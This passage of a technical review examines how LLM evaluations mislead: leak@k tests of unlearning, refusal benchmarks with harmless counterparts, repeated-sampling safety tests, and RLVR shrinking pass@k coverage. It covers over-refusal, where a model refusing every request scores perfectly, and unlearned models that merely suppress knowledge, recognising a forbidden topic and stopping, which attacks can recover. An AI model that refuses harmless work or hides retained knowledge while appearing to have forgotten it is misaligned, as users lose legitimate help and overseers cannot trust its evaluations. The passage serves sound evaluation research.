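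Testing only one sample per question can make suppression look more successful than it is. LoUK leaked in about 5% of single samples, but at least one of 128 samples leaked on 60% of questions. Average leakage can also hide leaks on questions that looked safe under greedy decoding. The NPO model leaked on 19% of questions under greedy decoding. With sampling, those questions leaked only 62% of the time, while the other 81% leaked 11% of the time. The two changes almost cancelled out, so the average rose only to 20.5%.

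The sampling settings also made a large difference. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with k when p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, but it did grow when p was 1, even at a temperature of 0.2. A model can therefore pass a test under one setting and leak under another without any change to its parameters.

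RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, samples from the model between rounds of training, adds any leaking responses to the forget set, and trains against them. Its leak@128 of 0.041 on TOFU is by far the lowest, and it did not damage the model's memory of the other authors. But RULE used the test's 400 questions for training and the test's score to identify leaks, so some of the improvement may be specific to those questions and that score. The gain was smaller on MUSE-News, where the training and test questions did not overlap. RULE's leak@128 there was 0.68, compared with 0.79 for BLUR-NPO and 0.94 for NPO, and its score on material the model was meant to retain was 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the original model.

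On WMDP, the NPO model's multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 26% however many samples the testers drew. This is close to chance for four options and could mean that the knowledge was gone. When the testers added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it 94.2% of the time, versus 12.4% for the original model. Its free-form answers were often gibberish, which leaked nothing. A model can therefore score zero on leak@k because it no longer works on the topic at all.

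### How much of the leakage is guessing?

One MUSE-News question asks what number replaced 666 on a Polish bus route to the town of Hel. The answer is 669. Reisizadeh and colleagues print the worst of 64 samples from each model, and the unlearned models and the model retrained without the article all produce 669. In two other examples, the retrained model produces the number of gigabytes that hackers stole from a weapons maker (100) and the number of jobs that Vodafone planned to cut (11,000).

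A model that never saw an article can still give answers that match it. A new bus number is likely to be close to the old one, 100 is a natural guess for a quantity of data, and other articles may have reported the job cuts. Given enough attempts, the model would produce any of these answers, and each would be counted as a leak.

The retrained row of the TOFU table shows the size of the effect. Without any training on the 20 authors, the model scores 0.169 on one sample and 0.622 on the best of 128. Some questions, such as an author's genre, have only a few plausible answers, and training on the other 180 invented authors probably helped the model guess them. The NPO model's 0.745 is 0.123 above the retrained model's best-of-128 score. The original model was 0.264 above it, so by this measure NPO removed about half of the excess, which is more than its raw score suggests.

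BLUR-NPO, LoUK, PMC and RULE all score below the retrained model at k = 128. Yoon and colleagues would also count this as a failure, since the aim is to match the retrained model. A pupil who gets every true-or-false question wrong must know the answers. Similarly, a model that scores below one that never learned the answers may still be singling out the right answers and avoiding them, or it may be giving no usable answers. Both can produce the same score, but reading the replies would help tell them apart.

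Whether a score below the baseline is a fault depends on the purpose. If the goal is to honour a request to delete data, the retrained model is the right reference. If the goal is to keep a model from giving out instructions for a weapon, a lower score is better, because a correct guess does as much harm as a remembered answer.

Retraining is often too expensive, but a tester can check for guessing without it by comparing how often the model gives the right answer with how often it gives wrong answers of the same kind. If 667, 668 and 670 are about as common as 669, the model is probably guessing. If 669 is far more common, the model may have kept the information. TOFU's original scoring similarly compared the probability of the right answer with the probabilities of wrong alternatives, then checked the result against a retrained model.

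### Unlearning by making the model more predictable

If sampling exposes what greedy decoding hides, one response is to make the samples more alike. Scholten and colleagues add an entropy term to an existing unlearning loss:

total loss = unlearning loss + λ_f × (entropy on forget questions) + λ_r × (entropy on other questions)

The entropy is computed from the next-token probabilities and averaged over the response. Because training lowers the total loss, a positive λ_f makes answers to the forget questions less varied, while a small negative λ_r keeps other answers varied. In the paper's example, the model must stop naming Harry Potter's best friends but should still name the capital of Canada.

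They reason that ordinary unlearning changes the most probable answer but leaves the old one in the distribution with a lower probability, so sampling can still produce it. Narrowing the distribution around the new answer prevents this, and they report that it substantially improves unlearning when answers are sampled.

Training can reduce measured leakage without removing any knowledge, by making the model more predictable. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" with probability 0.90, gives a wrong name with probability 0.08 and gives the forgotten name with probability 0.02. If training squares these probabilities and rescales them, the probability of the forgotten name falls to about 0.0005, and its chance of appearing in 64 samples falls from 73% to 3%. The three answers keep the same order, and the model still distinguishes the right name from the wrong one just as it did before.

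One of Scholten and colleagues' own scores rewards this predictability directly. For use during development, they suggest adding twice the standard deviation of the leakage to its average, with lower totals being better. If a response either leaks or doesn't, and leaks with probability p, the total is

p + 2√(p(1 − p))

A model that always leaks gets a total of 1, and so does a model that leaks one time in five. A model that leaks four times in five gets 1.6, so it scores worse than one that leaks every time. This happens because of the p(1 − p) term, which also gave constant failure a perfect variance score in the measures of consistency. The confidence limits recommended for final evaluations don't have this flaw.

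Reisizadeh and colleagues object that the entropy term reduces the variety of answers regardless of their meaning, whereas good unlearning should preserve variety and remove only the sensitive answers. In their test, NPO with the entropy term (NPO+ENT in the table) also leaked slightly more than plain NPO at every k.

However, this is weak evidence against the method. The loss they describe has no term that keeps other answers varied, and they used a learning rate of one millionth, a tenth of the rate they list for plain NPO on the same benchmark. The lower learning rate could by itself explain why more of the information survived.

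*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) spreads probability instead of concentrating it. It argues that a model that has forgotten something should be as uncertain as possible, so it raises the entropy among the tokens that were most probable before unlearning. If a one-token answer ended up as one of ten equally likely candidates, 64 samples would include it 99.9% of the time. Leak@k would be close to its maximum, although nothing in the model's output would indicate which of the ten was right.

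A model that never learnt a fact may show either low or high entropy when asked about it, so neither is a reliable sign of forgetting. When asked for the name of an invented author born in Tel Aviv, the retrained model gave the same wrong name, Amos Golan, under two different sampling settings. On other questions, a model that doesn't know the answer may give a different guess each time. The target entropy for each question should therefore be the retrained model's entropy on that question.

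*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025), later work by Scholten and others, uses collapse as the unlearning method. The method, listed in the table as PMC (partial model collapse), samples several responses to each forget question, uses a preference model to select among them, and trains the model on the selected responses, repeatedly. It doesn't need the forgotten answers for training, which is an advantage when they are private. PMC leaked less than any other method except RULE, but its score on the authors it was meant to retain fell from 0.369 to 0.235, so it also damaged knowledge outside the forget set.

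Three comparisons with a retrained model would help to show whether entropy training removes knowledge or only hides it. The first compares the full distribution of answers to the forget questions. If the knowledge is gone, both models should make similar guesses with similar frequency. If the entropy-trained model gives a fixed reply where the retrained model's guesses vary, that would indicate suppression. The second uses questions that depend on the forgotten facts but were not part of the training, because a narrow distribution on the trained questions needn't affect the answers to these. The third measures how quickly each model relearns the facts, since a model that has kept them should relearn them faster. The evidence so far doesn't include these comparisons for the entropy method.

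### Looking inside the model

Since outputs can mislead in both directions, some researchers look for knowledge in a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, give a model a question about a concept and the same question with the identifying name replaced. They subtract one set of activations from the other:

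difference = activations(question) − activations(question with the name replaced)

The subtraction cancels most of what the two questions share, such as grammar, and leaves what the name adds. They expect these differences to point in a similar direction across many questions if the model knows the concept, and to scatter if it doesn't. To measure the scatter, they split the questions into ten batches, average the differences within each batch, scale each average to length 1, and take the mean squared distance between pairs of these averages. The result is 0 when all ten point the same way and 2 when they are, on average, at right angles.

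In ten models of up to 14 billion parameters, questions about Harry Potter produced less scatter than questions about TOFU's invented authors, which no model could have known. The average gap was 1.2 on the scale from 0 to 2, measured at the layer where the gap was widest. A fixed layer four-fifths of the way through the model also separated the two sets of questions.

A flaw in the comparison could exaggerate the gap. TOFU has twenty questions per author, so the 100 questions about unknown concepts must involve at least five people, while all the Harry Potter questions are about one fictional world. Differences for several unrelated names might scatter even if the model knew all of them. A cleaner test would ask the same TOFU questions of a model trained on those authors and one trained without them.

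Peleg and colleagues also applied five unlearning methods to three models. After gradient ascent, Llama 3 8B scored 0.000 for word overlap with the forgotten answers, but its scatter barely differed from the original model's. If scatter is a sound measure of internal structure, this is a clear case of suppression. RMU, which disrupts the activations directly, changed the scatter more but did not bring it to the level expected of real ignorance.

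They then compared their measures with how much forgotten information four kinds of attack recovered. The significant correlations were moderate, with absolute values of about 0.5. Greater scatter was correlated with less recovery under one attack and more recovery under two others, so testers can't use scatter as a simple measure of safety. Unchanged scatter after unlearning is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is still there.

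Ren and colleagues describe a better-controlled experiment. It used TOFU-style questions about authors the model had unlearned, authors it had kept and authors it had never seen. After unlearning, the activations for kept and never-seen authors were still close together, while those for unlearned authors had moved far away. A model that had forgotten the unlearned authors should have treated them like the never-seen ones. When the researchers put a question about an unlearned author next to an ordinary question, the model did worse on the ordinary question too. It seems to have learnt to recognise the forbidden topic and stop answering when it comes up.

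Audits that search for hidden knowledge can also produce false positives. Ren and colleagues report that one powerful type of attack can make a model produce facts it was never trained on, because the attack supplies the information. Like leak@k, any such audit needs a model that never had the knowledge as a control.

### Refusing everything

Refusal training raises the same problem in a simpler form. A model that refuses every request scores 100% on a test of harmful requests and stays perfectly consistent when they are reworded. But it is useless, because it also refuses every harmless request.

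Testers therefore use paired sets, in which some requests deserve a refusal and others only look as if they do. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Many of the harmless prompts use an alarming word in an innocent sense, as in a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) has 600 harmful prompts and about 80,000 machine-written harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Around 1,000 of the harmless prompts are especially difficult. On OR-Bench, models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, so part of what looked like better safety was a greater readiness to refuse.

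The simplest summary of a paired test is

discrimination = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

The discrimination score is the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses minus the percentage of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does a model that answers everything. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, while another refuses 95% and 5%. The first does better on a test with only harmful requests, but its discrimination score is 59, compared with 90 for the second. The score treats answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one as equally serious, which would be wrong for a model that might help someone make a weapon, so testers should report both refusal rates as well as the difference.

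The harmless prompts must also resemble the harmful ones. If the harmless prompts are all requests for recipes, a model that refuses every prompt containing the word "kill" passes easily.

The TOFU table is a similar paired test, because its questions about authors to forget and authors to remember have the same form. PMC's low leakage looks less impressive given its losses on the authors to remember.

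### Refusals that change when the prompt doesn't

A model may also refuse a request once and comply with it later. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) repeatedly sent the same 90 prompts from 18 risk categories to four models, with 100 samples per prompt at a temperature of 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. GPT-4o mini labelled each response. The table shows the results for two of the models at a temperature of 0.

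| Label | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and coherent | 92.2% | 80.5% |
| Harmful | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| No explicit refusal | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| Incoherent | 6.1% | 0% |

Broadwater counts everything except the first row as failure, which gives failure rates of 7.8% and 19.5%. With three samples per prompt and a conventional safety score, the same models had looked almost equal, at 0.989 and 0.978. Broadwater concludes that testing each prompt only a few times hides real differences between models.

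The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the conventional score gives half credit for a response that lacks an explicit refusal, while the failure rate gives none. Applying the conventional scoring to the 100-sample labels gives about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma, still well below the reported scores. More samples make an average more precise but shouldn't move it in one direction, so some other difference between the tests probably accounts for the remaining gap.

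Repeated sampling reveals prompts that fail only occasionally. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, three samples will include one about 3% of the time and a hundred samples about 63% of the time. In Broadwater's data, the share of prompts with no failures was lower under repeated sampling for every model. Measuring consistency as the share of responses that match the majority would miss these failures, because 99 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions count as 99% consistent.

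GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% to about 3% when the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, while the other three models' rates changed little. Most of GPT-OSS's failures at 0 were incoherent text rather than harmful advice, so the improvement may have come from fewer garbled replies. Broadwater converts the rates into expected failures per 100,000 queries, about 19,500 for Gemma, but this estimate holds only if every query resembles the test prompts, which all came from risk categories.

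The labelling rules favour blunt refusals. If a prompt has a harmful purpose, the judge must mark any response without an explicit refusal as a failure, even if it is safe and steers the user towards something legitimate. Some of Gemma's 14.1% may be safe responses like these. Gemma's rate of harmful responses alone was still worse, at 5.4% compared with 1.3%.

An explicit refusal always counts as safe, and the test has no harmless counterparts to the harmful prompts. A model that refused everything would therefore have a failure rate of zero at every temperature. Sampling a harmless counterpart of each prompt just as often would identify such a model, because it would refuse both prompts in every pair every time.

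## Reinforcement learning on reasoning: more right first answers, fewer problems within reach

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually makes a model's first answer correct more often and its correct answers more repeatable. Yet several studies have found that the trained model solves fewer different problems than the original model when each gets many attempts per problem. Researchers disagree about whether the training removed an ability, made it harder to elicit, or merely reduced lucky guessing.

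### One success or success every time

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. Two measures describe its results over k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, while pass^k is the probability that all of them are. Pass@k matters when each attempt can be checked, as when a programmer runs code against tests, and pass^k matters when someone will act on every answer without checking it. Pass^k resembles the share of questions answered correctly under every phrasing, but it uses repeated samples instead of rephrasings.

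Testers don't know p, so they draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k estimate = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The first formula is the leak@k formula with correct answers in place of leaks, and both estimates are unbiased. Substituting c/n for p gives a pass@k that is too low on average. With two correct answers in ten samples, for example, the unbiased estimate of pass@4 is 67%, while the substitution gives 59%.

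### A test with 100 problems

A base model solves 80 of 100 problems with probability 0.2 per attempt and never solves the other 20. After training, the model solves 50 of the 80 with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest.

| Measure | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 (first-try accuracy) | 16% | 45% |
| pass@4 | 47% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 54% | 50% |
| pass@64 | 80% | 50% |
| pass^4 | 0.1% | 33% |

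The trained model is far more reliable, but it can no longer solve 30 of the problems. By the fifth attempt, the base model has solved more problems than the trained model. If the trained model also gives the same wrong answer every time to each problem it can't solve, it will score even higher on a consistency test.

The tester has to calculate pass@k for each problem before averaging. Putting the base model's average success rate of 16% into the formula would give a pass@64 of nearly 100%, even though the model never solves 20 of the problems.

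In a real test, "never solved" only means that no sampled attempt succeeded. After 256 failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success probability is still 1.2%. A problem can therefore drop out of the measured set of solvable problems even though the model still has a small chance of solving it.

### How rare correct solutions disappear

Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several attempts at the same problem. The model writes a group of attempts, often eight, and a program marks each final answer 1 or 0. GRPO then gives each attempt an advantage:

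advantage = (attempt's mark − group's average mark) / standard deviation of the group's marks

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong attempt's is −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the problem provides no training signal.

Suppose a problem has two correct solution paths, A with a probability of 10% and B with 1%, and that all other attempts fail. A group of eight includes A 57% of the time but includes B less than 8% of the time. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, use a simplified model in which each path has a score that determines its probability. The average push on a path's score is

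push = q × (s − average success rate)

where q is the path's current probability and s is how often it succeeds. A and B always succeed and the average success rate is 11%, so the push is 0.089 for A and 0.0089 for B. A's score therefore rises ten times as fast. At first both paths gain probability from the wrong attempts, but once A dominates, its continued rise takes probability from B as well.

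The training objective doesn't require this. In the optimum derived earlier for preference training, two responses with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio, so A would remain ten times as probable as B. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) makes a similar point and attributes the loss to training on small groups of samples. Some developers also leave out the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Without it, a model that always uses A earns the same reward as one that uses both paths.

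Losing B does no harm on this problem, because A still solves it. The danger is greater when the only correct path is rare. If its probability is 1%, about 92% of groups contain no correct attempt and give no signal to preserve it. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same parameters and may make this path even less likely. If its probability falls to 0.01%, the chance of finding it in 256 attempts drops from 92% to 2.5%.

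Training can affect performance on problems outside the training set only through this indirect effect, because the model never receives a reward for solving them. Most of the evidence that coverage shrinks comes from such problems.

### The claim that started the dispute

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K's school problems to the AIME, a difficult US competition. Both versions of each model received the same prompt, without worked examples, and were sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

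The trained models were better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128. Other trained models were nearly 30 points ahead on the 2024 AIME at k = 1 but fell behind at larger k. Yue and colleagues report the same reversal on programming and image tasks, where they usually compared the trained model with an instruction-tuned starting model.

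They conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, but adds no new reasoning and narrows the range of problems the model can solve. They also found that the base models were already fairly likely to produce the trained models' solutions. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions expanded the range of problems it could solve.

The results are strong evidence that pass@1 alone is a poor guide to coverage. A different prompt might still produce the missing solutions, so the results don't show that the trained model has lost them entirely. They also come from particular training runs, so they don't establish what future forms of RLVR could do.

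### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k counts base models' lucky answers as successes, since a model with enough attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts.

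Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written chain of thought (CoT) are correct. They compared DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained model, with its base model and used a smaller language model to judge the reasoning. On this measure, the trained model scored higher at every k up to 1,024. If the judge was accurate, much of the base model's apparent advantage on these problems came from correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

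Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning produces a right answer, β the same probability for unsound reasoning, and p_c the share of attempts with sound reasoning. If σ is the standard deviation of the marks, the average advantages in a large group are

sound reasoning: (1 − p_c)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p_c(α − β) / σ

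If sound reasoning is more likely to succeed, the first is positive and the second is negative. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and p_c = 0.3, they are about 1.18 and −0.51, so training should increase the share of sound reasoning.

The proof assumes groups large enough for these averages to hold. A group of eight often contains no rare correct solutions, which is the situation where Zhou expects losses. The proof also concerns the total probability of sound reasoning, so one sound approach could disappear while another becomes more common. The proof is therefore compatible with a loss of coverage.

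To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for problems that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had one for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. The GSM8K check is reassuring, but the AIME check is too small to rule out lucky guesses on harder problems.

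Programming is a better test because a program rarely passes a full set of unit tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found that the base models caught up in programming too. But Wen and colleagues cite another group whose trained model kept its advantage on a newer set of programming problems, so lucky answers in mathematics don't fully explain the disagreement.

### Longer training and more reliable steps

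*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) offers a different reply, that RLVR needs longer training and more varied tasks to produce new abilities. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one field and stopped before the models had explored enough. Liu and colleagues reported new patterns of reasoning after longer training but acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

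New abilities can also come from making familiar steps more reliable. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that when a solution needs several independent steps, the probability of completing it is the product of the probabilities of getting each step right. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes ten steps about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises the figure to 70%, the model succeeds about once in 35 attempts. It can then solve a problem that was practically impossible before, without having learnt any new kind of step.

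To test this, Wang and colleagues invented four systems of symbolic arithmetic that the models couldn't have encountered in pretraining. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The product of the success rates for individual steps predicted success on whole problems, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills got worse even as average performance improved, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a training objective based on average performance, not on each skill separately.

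This experiment weakens the argument that RLVR can't expand capability if it only changes the probabilities of existing behaviour. Capability here means what a model can produce in a practical number of attempts, so a large enough increase in probability counts as a gain. However, the systems in the experiment are artificial and divide neatly into steps, whereas in ordinary mathematics finding the right sequence of steps may be the difficult part.

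### Problems that enter and leave the solvable set

Pass@k can fall even if a model learns to solve some new problems, as long as it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tracked individual problems through training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 passes (or epochs), with eight attempts per problem in each pass. They also tested it on 976 problems from three other benchmarks, with 256 attempts per problem.

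The base model solved 711 of the test problems at least once and missed 265. By the last epoch, the model could solve 38 of the problems it had missed, but could no longer solve 152 of those it had solved.

| Change after 20 epochs | At least one correct sample | At least five correct samples |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that became solvable | 38 | 3 |
| Problems that stopped being solvable | 152 | 32 |

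The last column helps separate real changes from sampling luck. If the model's ability on a problem stayed the same and two sets of 256 attempts produced five successes in total, all five would fall in a particular set only about 3% of the time. Chance would also produce roughly as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 32 well-supported losses against three gains.

The evidence for gains is weaker. At the second epoch, 70 of the 265 missed problems had become solvable, but 43 of those had only one correct sample. Yuan and colleagues note that 68 problems were solvable at two or more consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model), which they consider harder to explain by luck. But this could happen without any improvement. If the base model had a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail all 256 attempts 28% of the time, and later checkpoints with the same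 chance would often solve the problem.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining, by which they mean continuing to train on a problem after the measure of interest has almost stopped responding. For pass@k, the benefit of a small increase in p is proportional to

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

If p is one in eight, pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can make the first answer more reliable, but it can barely improve pass@256, and it keeps concentrating the model's answers. One success in eight attempts doesn't prove that p is that high, since a problem with a 1% success rate also produces one occasionally. Even allowing for this uncertainty, Yuan and colleagues calculate that 97% of the potential benefit lies with problems that had no successes in eight attempts.

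The later epochs fit this account. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. This result is compatible with *ProRL*'s case for longer training, which concerns varied tasks rather than repeated training on the same mathematics problems.

Yuan and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Their version of the algorithm still lowers the probability of those wrong attempts, which leaves more probability for everything else. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on two difficult benchmarks. The model may have learnt something new, or its answers may have become more varied, and pass@256 doesn't distinguish between the two.

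The full method gives more weight to problems with few successes and ignores those the model solves in at least half of its attempts. On Minerva, it raised pass@1 from the base model's 24.4% to 37.1% and left pass@256 almost unchanged (80.9% to 81.1%). A standard algorithm, REINFORCE, lowered pass@256 to 72.4%. These results come from one training run per method on a single 7B model, but they suggest that first answers can improve without a large loss of coverage.

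### Which problems are at risk

Zhou defines pass@k inversion as a rise in pass@1 combined with a fall in pass@k at large k, and predicts that it mainly affects problems with rare correct solutions. The study's "boundary" class contains problems that the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. Easier problems should remain solvable because their training groups usually contain a correct answer, while harder problems have little coverage to lose.

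Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems. Average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. The standard deviation across the three runs was 0.7 points, so the overall drop of 0.8 points is too small to be convincing. Within the boundary class, however, Zhou reports that pass@256 fell by 39 points.

For this result, Zhou gives an average of 201 lost problems overall but 654 in the boundary class alone, although that class should be only part of the total. Rare solutions are plausibly the most at risk, but these figures don't reliably show how large the loss is.

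Zhou also tested a way to prevent it. When the base model failed all eight trial attempts at a training problem, the method gave the model being trained no reward for that problem and penalised it for moving away from the base model's behaviour. Average pass@1 rose to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%. This supports the view that ordinary training discards useful solutions, but it doesn't show whether an ordinarily trained model could still produce them with help.

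### The first step in Countdown

Zhou and Li tested this directly with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every valid solution, so researchers can measure solution coverage, the share of those solutions that a model finds in a fixed number of attempts.

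They treat the first number and operator as the opening. Both solutions above begin with "4 ×". The probability of solving a puzzle through a particular opening is then

P(choosing the opening) × P(finishing correctly after that opening)

Training could reduce either probability, so that the model tries that approach less often or becomes worse at carrying it out.

Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it on 150 puzzles with 320 attempts each.

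| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Pass@1 rose from 5.1% at step 50 to 32.3% at step 150 and then fell to 28.5%, while pass@256 and solution coverage dropped sharply after step 50. The final model still beat the base model on all three measures, partly because the base model rarely used the required answer format. The main loss is therefore relative to an earlier stage of training, whereas Yue and colleagues reported losses relative to the base model. A second series of models, trained with GRPO, also lost coverage as pass@1 rose.

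To find where the loss occurred, Zhou and Li calculated how probable valid solutions were at steps 25 and 275. On geometric average, tokens before the first operator became about 90 times less probable, and later tokens only about 1.3 times less. The model had largely stopped choosing those openings, but after one, the rest of the solution was still nearly as probable as before.

Supplying the opening confirmed this. For each puzzle, the researchers chose up to two openings that could lead to a solution and checked how often the final model completed a solution that used them. The rate was 1.8% with no opening supplied and 21.2% when the prompt included a line such as "Let me try: 4 *". With the same help, the model at step 50 reached 11.3%, so the final model was better at finishing these solutions even though it chose them less often.

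The clearest evidence comes from 28 openings that led to solutions at step 50 but never did in 320 attempts at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these openings, the final model completed 52.9% of its attempts, compared with 47.5% at step 50. Training had made the model less likely to choose these openings, but it could still finish solutions that began with them.

The solutions could still be out of reach in practice. Thirty-three puzzles that the model had solved at step 50 remained unsolved at step 275 after 2,048 attempts each. Zhou and Li added a workable opening to failed attempts at these puzzles, and 17.6% of the continuations reached a solution through it. But restarting the failed attempts without an opening also produced some valid solution 11.7% of the time, so part of the recovery may have come from the restart. The program had also already checked that each supplied opening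 could work, which is a hint that a user with an unfamiliar problem would rarely have.

### Recovering lost solutions

Zhou and Li next looked for ways to recover coverage without supplying an opening. They compared several methods on 100 puzzles, with 64 attempts at each.

| Method | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Final model | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Prompt asking for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
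| Temperature raised from 0.7 to 1 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Some later layers blended with step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Half of the attempts from step 50 | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Blending the parameters in layers 20 to 28 with those from step 50 raised coverage from 11.1% to 15.2%, so the model found about four more of every 100 valid solutions. Zhou and Li describe this as a 37% gain in one place and 38% in another, but these percentages are relative to the 11.1% and don't measure how much of the lost coverage was recovered. They found no loss of pass@1, although the result was too uncertain to meet their own test for showing that it was unchanged.

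This method puts older parameters back into the model, so it doesn't prove that the final model still contained the missing solutions. The experiments with supplied openings are better evidence for that because they changed only the prompt. The weak results for prompting and temperature show that a tester can try these obvious remedies and still miss suppressed abilities.

RLVR also made the first step less varied in larger models on six ordinary mathematics benchmarks, but this had little effect on how many problems they solved within 64 attempts. In Qwen2.5 7B, the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30%, while pass@64 rose from 75.4% to 76.0%. In the 14B model, the entropy fell by 41% and pass@64 stayed at 77.4%.

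The training before RLVR may matter too. Zhou and Li found that Olmo 3's pass@64 rose from 78.4% to 82.8% during its RLVR stage, while the variety of its first calculations fell only slightly. This agrees with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that most of Olmo 3's narrowing happened in earlier stages.

### Looking for changes in the reasoning itself

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked at a model's activations to see whether RLVR changed how the model represents arithmetic mistakes. They used 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small model, from steps 200 to 2,600 of its RLVR training. Over those steps, pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The pass@256 measurement appears to cover only 128 problems, so the increase is about three problems.

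Bangera and Gupta took problems that the model had solved and planted an error in an early step, for example by adding 3 to one of the numbers. They trained simple classifiers called probes to detect the error from the model's activations in a later step that depended on it. When the error was adding 3, the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 across all 13 checkpoints, and it was similarly flat for two other kinds of error.

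To check that their method could detect change, Bangera and Gupta trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer but did little better than chance at the intermediate reasoning steps. They conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

This fits the view that RLVR mainly changes which abilities a model uses, but it is weak evidence for the broader claim in the title. A probe can detect information in the activations that the model does not use. Recognising a planted arithmetic error is also a different skill from finding a way to solve a problem. Accuracy improved only slightly, so there may have been little internal change to find.

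The most important gap in the series is at the start. Bangera and Gupta's first checkpoint had already been through 200 steps of RLVR, and they didn't test the model from before that training, so they couldn't measure any change in its reasoning during those steps. Those steps could matter most, because Yuan and colleagues found that most of the gain in pass@1 came early in training.

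## When fewer different answers mean a better model

Losing solutions in the Countdown experiments was harmful because those solutions were correct. But many of the answers that training removes are wrong, and training is meant to remove them. When a question has one right answer, some loss of variety is unavoidable, because probabilities add up to one and any probability the right answer gains must come from wrong ones.

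A diversity score that ignores quality can't show whether a loss of diversity matters. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that random tokens are maximally diverse but useless.

### Splitting the loss

Consider a problem with many valid solutions. A tester draws 100 samples before training and 100 after it, and counts the distinct solutions.

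| Distinct solutions | Before | After | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 8 | 4 |
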